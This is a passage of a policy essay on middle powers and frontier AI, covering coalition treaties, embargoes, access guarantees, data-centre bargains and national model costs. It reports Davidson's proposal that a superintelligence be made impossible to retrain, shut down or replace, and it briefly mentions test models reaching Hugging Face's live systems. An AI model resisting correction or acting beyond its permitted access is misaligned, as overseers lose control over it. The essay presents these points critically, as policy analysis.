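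Some allies have done well out of a similar choice. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up on full technological independence in return for American models and huge investments in data centres. It had money, energy and a useful location to bargain with, and Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But the UAE has this influence because American companies still need what it offers, and a country with superintelligence might not need any of it. The UAE also signed the Call for Control in September, so it does not seem to be relying on the United States alone.

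The wager looks much less desperate if AI never becomes that powerful. The best Chinese models have so far stayed within months of the best American ones, and if neither country can gain a large lead, siding with one of them is an ordinary alliance. Even then, middle powers such as France and Japan would lose much of their diplomatic influence if American companies automated large parts of their economies.

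### An agreement that starts with middle powers

The same team, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, followed the forecast with a paper on how middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence. They argue that countries too weak to stop the race alone could stop it together through a binding agreement.

The agreement would take effect only when its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. A group that large could put real pressure on a superpower, and middle powers could form it even if no superpower joined. Countries that signed early would run less risk, because they would not have to confront anyone until the group reached that size.

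The population requirement is the harder one to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. To reach 20%, they would need India or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India and Brazil did not sign even the non-binding Call for Control, and Indonesia and Pakistan have joined China's organisation in Shanghai.

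Members would ban work towards superintelligence at home and let others verify compliance. For detailed rules, the team recommends a framework such as the MIRI treaty, which limits chips and research and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, would also have governments monitor the chip supply chain. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues also gives countries a reason to join, since only members could own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Most middle powers would give up little because they have no frontier developer, but France and Canada would give up more, including any hope of Mistral or Cohere catching up.

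Members would then put pressure on countries outside the agreement, in rising steps:

1. From the start, they would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a non-member pursued dangerous AI research, they would tighten the export controls.
3. If it went further, they would impose targeted sanctions.
4. Broad trade embargoes would follow, and finally complete economic isolation.
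5. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.

The agreement would fix a penalty for each red line in advance, and every member would impose it at the same time. A superpower would know what to expect, and to retaliate it would have to act against the whole group.

Even the first step would hurt the members, because they import nearly all their frontier AI and would be restricting their own supply. They would face some of the disruption that Washington caused in June.

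The team cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for such trade rules. The treaty bars members from selling certain chemicals to countries outside it. American chemical companies did not want to lose foreign customers, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. Trade rules can therefore help bring in a superpower. But the United States had helped write the convention and was already destroying its own chemical weapons, whereas the American government today wants to build more powerful AI.

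Each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually one superpower might join so that it could turn the whole coalition against its rival. The other would then face isolation and probably follow. The team thinks this could work through diplomacy and trade alone if it happened early. Once a superpower believed that superintelligence was within reach, even complete isolation might not stop it, because it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

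### Selling only tested models

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr also want middle powers to use their markets, but for a more limited purpose. In an October commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members set common safety requirements. To sell AI in those countries, a company would have to test each model before release and accept independent audits.

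The governments would also pool money for their safety institutes, share testing facilities, and collect reports of AI incidents in a common system. LaForge and Orr want them to bring a joint agenda, including clear red lines, to the Geneva summit in June 2027.

This would give the testing institutes a power they now lack, because a company that refused a test would lose its customers in every member country. A small state could rely on a larger member's tests. Governments would not have to agree about superintelligence to take part, and one worried mainly about fraud or hospital security would have reason enough to join.

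However, the rule would apply only to models that a company wants to sell. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it in its own research without seeking access to a foreign market. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's live systems in July did so during a test, and a rule about sales would not have prevented that.

The EU has tried to use its market to change how foreign companies behave, but Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that this will keep working. He argues that it works best the first time, when officials can settle the details quietly, as they did with the EU's data protection law. Foreign companies then build their products around the rules, which become hard to remove. By the time of the AI Act, politicians everywhere were paying attention. The EU has delayed enforcement of the act several times, and Leicht expects developers to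 ask the American government for help if they find a duty too burdensome.

Leicht accepts that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is an effective tool for implementing the law, but doubts whether the EU could enforce a rule that seriously hurt a developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, but argues that regulating without building anything manages dependence without ending it. LaForge and Orr have a partial answer, because a market that included India and Japan would be much harder for developers to abandon than Europe's alone.

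### Carney's appeal and what followed

Any such coalition needs governments willing to organise it, and Canada has been the most vocal. In *Davos 2026*, his January address to the World Economic Forum, Carney (2026) said that great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with one of them accepts what it is offered, while its neighbours compete to be more accommodating. The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan he doesn't believe in order to avoid trouble, and Carney used this image to urge countries to take their own signs down.

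He wanted countries to form different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said only that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the giant cloud companies. He did not propose stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

Carney repeated the appeal in Dublin in June, just after Anthropic had withdrawn its models. According to *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026), he said that Canada and the EU together had more people and a stronger defence than the United States or China, and a comparable economy. This overstates their strength. China has almost three times as many people, and the United States spends about twice as much on its armed forces.

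At the G7 summit a few days later, Carney agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to BetaKit. A policy adviser at that month's meeting in Ottawa complained that little had followed the Davos speech. Another participant had just returned from California, where people working on frontier models said they did not trust their own government and so wanted middle powers to do more.

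Canada has not passed a comprehensive AI law, either. The government proposed one in 2022, but the bill died in January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes the strategy that replaced it as a mix of investment in Canadian computing, laws against specific harms, and coalitions on particular issues. Critics object that the new strategy is largely voluntary. Canada will find it hard to insist that American developers run safety tests it does not require of Canadian ones.

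Other governments would have to help. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, written for the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the EU and its members would have to play a major part. But Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* calls the response to the speech "distinctly patchy". It reports that India, Brazil and South Africa are not sure who appointed Canada to lead, and that officials in Tokyo say only the United States can deter China. The article also describes some successes, such as European governments standing by Denmark when Trump threatened to take Greenland. After financial markets reacted badly, he settled for a security pact.

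Carney's coalitions may also depend too much on the people who form them. Michael Manulak, who studies international affairs at Carleton University, said in HeadTopics' *Carney's Ad Hoc Coalitions Raise Concerns Over Sidelining UN* that such coalitions can act fast in a crisis but could collapse when governments change. David Angell, a senior Canadian diplomat, replied that they are a rapid response to a serious situation. Finland's ambassador to Canada said they complement the UN.

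At the end of November, Canadian officials disclosed that intruders, apparently using AI tools, had broken into government networks and taken information, in a breach that affected the defence and foreign ministries. ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) reports that Carney then called for international coordination and said he had discussed it with Trump, Macron and Burnham. He thinks the next six months will show whether the leading AI powers can agree on safety measures. So Carney now hopes to persuade the superpowers directly, and neither he nor any other leader has proposed the embargoes in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan.

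### Would members enforce the agreement?

Conjecture and ControlAI's proposed coalition would need members to enforce the agreement as well as sign it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that leaders may refuse to commit to enforcement, especially if it could involve force. But it adds that leaders worried enough to hold back their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish countries that don't.

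That reply is much weaker for middle powers. If the United States stopped training stronger models, it would give up so much that other governments could conclude its fear was real. Kenya would give up almost nothing by promising not to build superintelligence, so the promise would be little evidence of whether it would join an embargo against its trading partners. The early import restrictions would be a better test, because they would cost every member something.

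### Would a superpower give way?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) formally models when a superpower would choose a moratorium over a race. The choice depends on how capable each side is, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the outcome is. A moratorium becomes attractive when the expected cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of winning. The paper finds little room for a moratorium now but some signs that this is changing.

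A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a coalition could influence a government's decision to race. Suppose the government values winning at 100 points, thinks it has an even chance of winning, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The expected benefit of racing is 50 points, so the government will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would do more than 500 points of damage. An embargo that did 20 points of damage would lower that threshold to 300. If the government instead came to believe the chance of catastrophe was 20%, the threshold would fall to 250 without any embargo. Middle powers might therefore achieve as much by producing convincing evidence of danger as by cutting trade.

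Middle powers would also have trouble making an embargo effective. MIRI argues that a partial coalition could hold back superintelligence if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have most of the factories, but American companies design most of the chips and dominate cloud computing.

The plan's last step, in which one superpower joins to gain an advantage over the other, depends on their rivalry, but in the autumn of 2026 the two were getting along better. Hindustan Times reports that some American and Chinese officials have begun to call their countries a "G2", and that neither Trump nor Xi seems inclined to allow more outside oversight of their AI companies. The article argues that a middle power can sometimes stand up to one superpower but has less hope against two with the same interests.

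Critics also objected that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might put up with almost any economic damage. The Conjecture and ControlAI team accepts this, and says it is why the agreement includes a right of self-defence. They would be surprised if governments organised quickly enough to avoid needing any of the penalties. They hope economic measures would at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. But their earlier paper judged nuclear threats by middle powers "exceedingly shaky". The new plan adds milder penalties before nuclear threats, but if the milder penalties failed, members would face the same problem.

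### The risk of provoking the superpowers

The United States could retaliate long before the coalition resorted to embargoes. Brookings expects Washington to respond even to a cautious group of middle powers that wanted only to build some AI of its own. It could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten cloud contract terms, or use military alliances to discourage countries from joining. It could also restrict imports of chips and chipmaking equipment under Section 232, a trade law that allows such restrictions for national security reasons.

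Washington already seems wary of rival groups. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, and its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter barring signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's organisation in Shanghai, but the draft did not name China, and its wording could cover a coalition of democracies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

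Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to use their place in the chip supply chain to exert pressure. This is sensible advice for countries that want more independence, but a coalition that followed it could not force a superpower to stop.

The self-defence clause is riskier still. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and few lawyers would count training a model as an attack. A government that claimed otherwise would give a superpower reason to see it as a military threat. It would also come close to the preventive strike that the team's own forecast lists among the disasters to avoid. MIRI defends its own treaty by arguing that states which grasp the danger may strike anyway, and that agreed rules would make this less likely. That argument is more convincing when the superpowers have accepted the rules than in the middle-power plan, where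 they would be the targets.

Leicht warns that the Conjecture and ControlAI plan would do political damage inside the United States, where safety advocates are already accused of wanting to import European rules. The plan would look like an attempt to regulate American companies without asking American voters. He praises the paper for its honesty about what it would take to change AI development from outside. But he thinks middle powers should focus on defending themselves against misuse and economic decline, which would leave them stronger if they later tried to influence developers.

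### Could the United States pick off members one at a time?

Washington may be able to break up a coalition by offering one member a trade deal and threatening another with tariffs. Leicht says the plan has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and the members' very different political interests make this worse.

The team argues that because members would act together, a superpower would have to spread its retaliation across all of them. This helps against a superpower that punishes every member, but it does not answer the objection about pressure on a single country. The team concedes that the first version of the plan did not deal with this properly, and suggests very heavy penalties for members that leave. Penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join, particularly small states that could be caught between American tariffs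 and the coalition's sanctions.

The team relies most on the last reply. They argue that bribes and threats would have little effect on leaders who believe that even the best outcome of the race would leave their country at the mercy of a single superpower. But the coalition would need leaders who believe this in dozens of countries, and their successors would have to believe it too after every election.

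## The case for negotiating guaranteed access

A coalition that needs determined leaders in dozens of countries may never form. Some writers think smaller countries should stop trying to restrain or match the superpowers and instead bargain for access guarantees, which are binding promises from Washington or the developers not to withdraw American models arbitrarily.

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a middle power needs the best models, not just good ones. Its firms may lose customers to rivals with stronger AI. Its ministries may struggle to handle a flood of AI-generated filings and legal challenges. Criminals and hostile states will attack with stolen or near-frontier models, so the country's defenders need tools at least as good.

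Until 2026 a country could pay for access to such models. A month before the June order, Leicht gave three reasons in *Cut Off* why this would end. First, developers will hold back dangerous models and vet customers more strictly, partly to stop rivals from training on the models' answers. Second, once officials control who gets a model, they may also trade access for concessions on other matters. Third, a software company can supply another licence at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model takes time on scarce chips, so a large foreign market attracts an AI developer less than it attracted Microsoft.

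Dean Ball, an American policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have commercial reasons to sell widely. They earn their best margins in the few months before competitors catch up, and they would not build a $100 billion data centre to serve only a hundred approved companies. Developers need foreign customers in the long run, but while chips are scarce they can choose which ones to serve.

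### Trading help against China for access

Davidson proposes the boldest plan in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, an essay for the research group Forethought. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, after which the United States might produce as much as 99% of the world's output. But he thinks Washington cannot be sure of beating China without its allies' chips, machines, diplomacy and armed forces. He argues that the allies should help and, in return, demand the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their militaries.

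Davidson suggests several ways to keep the bargain in force. A country could host secure data centres, use so much AI that losing its business would hurt the sellers, and buy large stakes in AI companies once they list on the stock market. It would also need an alternative to the United States, and he sees China as the only one. If Washington withheld its models, allies should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to Beijing. Much later, they might demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

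If all this failed to keep the allies strong, they would fall back on demanding that the Americans design superintelligence to refuse to attack or dominate other countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. But the promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain the system, switch it off or replace it. Davidson admits that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, and that Americans might find the idea insane. The arrangement would also remove the human control that most safety proposals try to preserve.

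Allies lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so Davidson wants them to start now with smaller requests. They could ask to see the written rules for the models the American government uses, and insist that military AI comply with international law.

The plan works only while Washington fears losing to China, and relations between the two improved in the autumn of 2026. The White House had SK Telecom cut off from Mythos over alleged Chinese ties, so an ally that followed Davidson's advice to cultivate Beijing as a fallback could lose the access it was trying to protect.

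### Leicht's objections to regulating and building

Leicht, a fellow at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, opposes using a country's limited leverage to seek rules for American developers, because the country would bear the retaliation while the whole world benefited from safer models. He thinks middle powers have more urgent problems at home. He points out that if AI moves income from workers to American developers, Washington can tax the developers and share out the money, but a middle power cannot.

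Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions partly supports this scepticism, since only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law. But they also cite the counterargument that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, so a developer would have to apply them everywhere unless it maintained a separate European model.

Leicht is just as critical of national models. He argues that a government that ignores AI can change course after a shock, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will hear that things are going well and wait another year. It may also protect the champion by steering public contracts to it, which leaves domestic firms with worse tools. He favors only modest support for such companies and would rather governments concentrate on using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that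 middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

The June order cast doubt on this position. That month, Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI" and estimated that a serious alternative would cost about $500 billion over four years. He does not expect governments to pay that, so he still considers access deals the realistic option.

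### Data centres in exchange for models

Others reached a similar conclusion after June. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said that Europe could not compete with the United States in developing models like Mythos or Fable 5, The Decoder reported. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy.

The venture investor Judith Dada presents a more ambitious version in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*. She supports European attempts to build frontier models but wants insurance in case they fail. She proposes that countries controlling different parts of the AI supply chain negotiate together. Europe would also raise its share of the world's compute from 5% to 20% within five years, by speeding up permits and generating more energy. American firms could build there if they guaranteed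 access for science, cyber-defence and the armed forces.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht explains how such a contract might be self-enforcing. The host country offers cheap or guaranteed electricity, and the company promises always to supply its frontier models. If the company breaks the promise, the host cuts the power. *The Moonshot* estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs roughly $50 billion, so the company would have a lot to lose. If Washington ordered the company to withhold its models, the company would have the same reason to lobby against the order.

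This mechanism is weaker than it looks. In June the government made the decision, and Anthropic obeyed the same day even though it bore the commercial loss. A host that cut the power would also shut down any services its own hospitals and firms ran at the site.

Europe would also have to make large concessions. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike points out that chips are scarce, so each gigawatt of data centres built in Europe means one fewer in Virginia or the Gulf. Europe starts behind on electricity costs, grid connections and permits, and she expects companies to ask for tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power. They could demand even more because of Trump's threat in November to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

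Röttger's trade threats have a legal basis. Since December 2023 an EU law has allowed the bloc to restrict trade, services and public contracts in response to economic coercion. But the law covers attempts to force a change of policy, and Washington demanded nothing of Europe in June.

### What a guarantee would contain

Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to use a bilateral agreement to set out each side's obligations, rules on data and the conditions for suspending the agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski's proposed strategy also includes negotiated guarantees. A useful agreement would have to address what went wrong in June.

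| Clause | What the producer state would promise | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | To restrict a model only for listed dangers, and to show the evidence to the ally's testers | The Commerce Department gave no details of the threat |
| Notice | To warn users in advance, except in an emergency, so that they can move to another model | Customers lost both models in one evening |
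| Exemption for allies | To leave approved users in allied countries out of general restrictions | The organisations that first regained Mythos 5 were American |
| Remedy | To submit disputes to a joint panel with a deadline, and to require refunds or a substitute service | Most customers had no contractual remedy |
| Emergency access | To keep hospitals, power grids and security agencies supplied during a dispute | Foreign institutions lost a tool they were using to find weaknesses in their systems |

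Emergency access matters most for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). It later extended access to partner countries, but the order came less than two weeks after that (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

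The United States has made exceptions to its export controls for allies before. In 2024 it began letting approved organisations in Australia and Britain receive much of its defence technology without individual licences, after both countries tightened their own controls. An exemption for AI would probably require similar tightening, which would leave the ally less free to decide whom it sells to.

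A company can guarantee only part of the access a country needs. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* compares the risks of importing AI to those posed by three kinds of supplier. The first is like a software vendor that keeps raising its prices, and buyers can protect themselves by staying able to switch. The second is like OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and holds back supply, perhaps to use its chips for training or for customers at home. Buyers cannot stockpile AI, but they can spread their purchases across providers and locations. The third and worst is like Russia and cuts off supply altogether. To guard against this, Leicht recommends a few high-security data centres for national security work and a second-tier developer, such as Mistral, among close allies.

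A contract with a developer can cover prices and shortages, but it cannot rule out a government cut-off, because an American company cannot lawfully promise to disobey an export order. Only Washington can promise not to cut off access, and it would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, as governments do in trade treaties. If the United States alone decided what counted as a threat, it could avoid its duties to give notice and to exempt allies whenever it liked. The other clauses therefore depend on published grounds for using the exception and on someone other than the United States being able to examine the evidence.

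### What allies have obtained so far

The United Arab Emirates has made large concessions and investment pledges to gain access to frontier AI. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the firm in April 2024. In March 2025 the country pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later it promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would host, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones.

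According to press reports in May 2025, a preliminary agreement would have let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. That November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 for G42, about a third of its expected annual share.

The terms Washington published covered chips, investment and security but did not promise continued access to models. Users in Abu Dhabi lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everybody else. Hosting data centres has also brought physical danger. According to Gupta, Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain during this year's war.

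Countries without the Emirates' money can turn to the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies offer packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government helps to finance the sale. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes additions that Kratsios announced at the Delhi summit. One would include leading AI companies from partner countries in the American packages, others would provide finance through bodies such as the World Bank, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps would help governments use AI in public services.

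These measures help a country buy and use American AI, but they do not limit the US government's power to cut off the supply. The Atlantic Council warns that selling allies an entirely American system adds to their fear of a "kill switch", and it recommends combining American and allied products.

Britain's experience shows that a broader deal can easily stall. Leicht considered the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States perhaps the closest existing model for what he wants, but it was on hold by February 2026. He says the Trump administration habitually bargains over everything at once, so a dispute about food standards can hold up an agreement on technology.

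Leaders at the G7 summit in Évian in June also discussed access to American AI. Macron urged the United States to share its best AI, and Carney agreed that Washington could lead an AI coalition. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, attended as guests alongside heads of state, according to *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (2026). A coalition led by the United States would give its members a better claim to American models, but it would also let Washington decide who belonged.

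The Pax Silica partnership expanded soon afterwards. Ten more partners, including Germany and the Netherlands, joined in late June, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. The partnership covers minerals, energy, chips and manufacturing. Its members are thus cooperating on the inputs that Davidson wants allies to trade for access, but they have no published guarantee of models in return.

### The satellite navigation precedent

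Europe has faced a similar choice before, over satellite navigation. The American military runs GPS and used to blur the civilian signal deliberately, so that a receiver could be wrong by as much as 100 metres. In 1996 President Clinton promised to keep the signal free for users worldwide and to end the blurring within ten years, which he did in May 2000. In 2007 the United States decided to buy new satellites that could not blur the signal in that way.

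Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the United States was an ally and keeping its word. In December 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would otherwise become a technological vassal. That same month the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European allies objecting that the planned signals could interfere with military GPS. European governments approved the project in March 2002 and agreed with Washington on compatible signals in 2004. Galileo began service in December 2016, eight years after its original target, and cost more than €10 billion, about three times the early estimate.

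Supporters of guarantees can point out that the United States kept its promise on GPS for decades. But that promise was easier to keep because satellites broadcast to everybody, so an extra user costs nothing and Washington cannot easily single out one customer. An AI developer uses computing power to serve each user and can block a single account.

The GPS promise also became more convincing when the United States gave up the equipment it would have used to break that promise. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to store a model's weights in an allied country, under that country's control. Developers would resist this because they fear theft, and the US government might well forbid it.

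Europe kept using GPS while it built Galileo, and most phones now use both. But a frontier AI developer would cost far more than Galileo, and helping to pay for a joint system does not guarantee continued access to it. Britain helped fund Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU.

### Can a contract hold?

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks no such contract would last. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she responds to a later proposal by Leicht that America supply the models and Europe the factories and industrial data. She argues that the profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A manufacturer that had built its processes around one model, and fed it years of prices, designs and correspondence, would have none. She adds that Europe has made this mistake before,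 when it trusted search engine and app store companies to share their gains fairly with the businesses that relied on them.

Leicht's earlier advice partly answers her. He recommends that buyers sign separate contracts with several suppliers and build their software so that they can switch models. That protects a manufacturer against a greedy supplier. But if Washington restricted every American developer at once, switching would help only if the replacement was Chinese or European.

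Supporters also reply that a guarantee can be worth having even if Washington could still break it. With each data centre, contract and foreign customer, more Americans would lose money from a cut-off, which would increase the pressure to end it quickly.

The value of a guarantee depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy and his colleagues' term for the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap stays small, a country that loses access can switch to an open-weight model and hardly needs a guarantee. If the gap becomes large and progress is fast, access becomes far more valuable, but the United States also has more reason to restrict it, so a guarantee would be hardest to uphold when allies most needed it.

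They recommend acquiring leverage early, because a position that American developers depend on is useful in almost every future they consider. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to *The Moonshot*, proposes that allies pool such positions and bargain for access before they consider a joint laboratory. Bargaining would take a similar political effort to creating the laboratory but would be less daunting.

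Leicht expects allies to remain vulnerable even with good access deals. Europeans, he writes, will still check their phones in the morning to see whether they have lost their AI overnight.

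## The case for building AI at home or jointly

A foreign government can break a promise of access, but it cannot easily withdraw a model when the weights, the chips and the people who run them are all inside the country that uses it. ECFR calls home-built models the more secure option for middle powers, especially for sensitive government work, but says that catching up with the United States or China would probably cost more than any one middle power can afford.

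Some governments are building their own models or computing centres anyway. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Under other proposals, several countries would share the cost. How far either approach can go depends on how much frontier AI costs and how fast that cost is rising.

### What the frontier costs

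The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while the chip performance a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year. Together, these trends imply that the cost of training grows about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. At 3.5-fold a year, a government that could just afford a frontier training run today would need more than forty times as much money for one in three years.

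Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Buying the chips costs more, at $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000, which they treat as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. Such a cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts, enough for well over 100,000 American homes. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

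Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, failed attempts and answering customers' requests, which is called inference. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on inference, out of $9.7 billion in total, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

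According to Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model, and money alone does not buy the know-how that the leading companies have built up. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

### How quickly an existing ability gets cheaper

As training methods improve, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper from Epoch AI, compared 231 models and found that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The paper covered only pre-training.

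Later estimates using other methods were similar. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked how fast the price of running open-weight models fell at a fixed level of performance, then removed the part due to cheaper hardware. The remaining gain was about three times a year, or a halving every seven and a half months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about four times a year, or a halving every six months.

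MIRI's newer *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure. It looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing, and finds that the computing needed for a given level halves every two months. It compares finished models on an index of benchmark tests, so it probably includes gains from post-training that the 2024 study left out. Some of the improvement may also come from distillation, which is possible only while developers can query a stronger model. The paper's average depends on weights the analyst chose by judgement.

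The difference matters to a finance ministry. A year later, an ability that cost $100 million in computing to train would cost about $35 million at the eight-month rate and less than $2 million at MIRI's rate.

Together, these trends give a rough estimate of how far a poorer developer would trail the leaders. Each year, the leaders' costs grow by a factor of 3.5, better methods cut the computing needed for an existing ability by a factor of 2.8, and better chips make that computing 1.5 times cheaper. Matching a year-old model therefore costs about a fifteenth of what the leaders now spend on a new one. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' budget would trail by about ten months, and one with a hundredth by about twenty. If MIRI's rate is right, a developer with a tenth of the budget would trail by only five months.

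This calculation assumes that the team is as skilled as the leaders' teams and that the budget grows as fast as theirs. With a flat budget, the developer would fall another five or six months behind each year at the slower rate, so a government that funds only one good model will soon have an outdated one.

Chinese companies have shown that it is possible to stay close behind the leading AI developers on a small budget. Z.ai spent about $310 million in six months of 2025, according to Voronoi. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking tasks, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. But Z.ai can hire from a much larger pool of AI engineers than most middle powers have.

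### Where a model some months behind is enough

Trailing the frontier by half a year or more does not matter for many government uses of AI. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, even though Apertus is well below the frontier. The canton wanted good translation that kept its documents private, so a frontier model's other abilities, such as proving theorems, would have added little.

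Older AI models can also help with much of the routine work of cyber-defence. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting through security logs, writing rules that detect intrusions, deciding which software flaws to patch first, and reviewing code. The AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which an older model can help find.

A trailing model is much less useful against an attacker who has a better one. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, whereas the best closed models averaged about twenty successes. Britain's cyber agency found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months before. If that number grew at a constant rate, a model six months behind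 would complete a little over half as many steps as the newest. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a trailing capability gives a country a minimum level of ability but does not make it equal to the leaders.

Companies that compete abroad have the same problem, so a modest national model is easiest to justify for public services, local languages and confidential records.

### What governments have built so far

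The best evidence on national programmes comes from the index that CNAS first published in April 2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets out three tests for including a project:

1. A government must support it materially, through a formal instrument such as a contract or law and a contribution such as money, land or computing time.
2. The project must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for security, the economy or culture.
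3. It must include real investment in computing, models or data. Where the budget is public, the minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data.

The index leaves out the United States and China, projects from before December 2022, and contracts that simply buy commercial AI off the shelf.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's account of the April edition, the United Arab Emirates and Japan made up over two-thirds of all disclosed investment. About 70% of projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. These figures changed only slightly in the August update, with the two countries' share falling to just under two-thirds and the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rising from 31% to 37%.

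The funding totals are the weakest part of the index because they combine announced plans, signed contracts and actual spending. They therefore reflect what is planned better than what has been delivered. The partner figures are more reliable because CNAS counts any company whose technology a project needs, even without a formal agreement. But a project that does not name its chip supplier can still look more independent than it is.

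CNAS finds that disclosed spending outside the ten biggest spenders rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars per country. That is about a tenth of the price of one 100,000-chip cluster. Most governments with model projects therefore adapt somebody else's open-weight model to their own languages and laws.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by the index's co-author Pablo Chavez in Consensus Drift, counts which models they chose. Of the 36 cases in the April data, 14 used Meta's Llama, 7 used France's Mistral, 6 used Google's Gemma and 5 used Alibaba's Qwen. Meta has since declined to publish the weights of its newer Muse Spark model, and Alibaba has hinted at a similar change.

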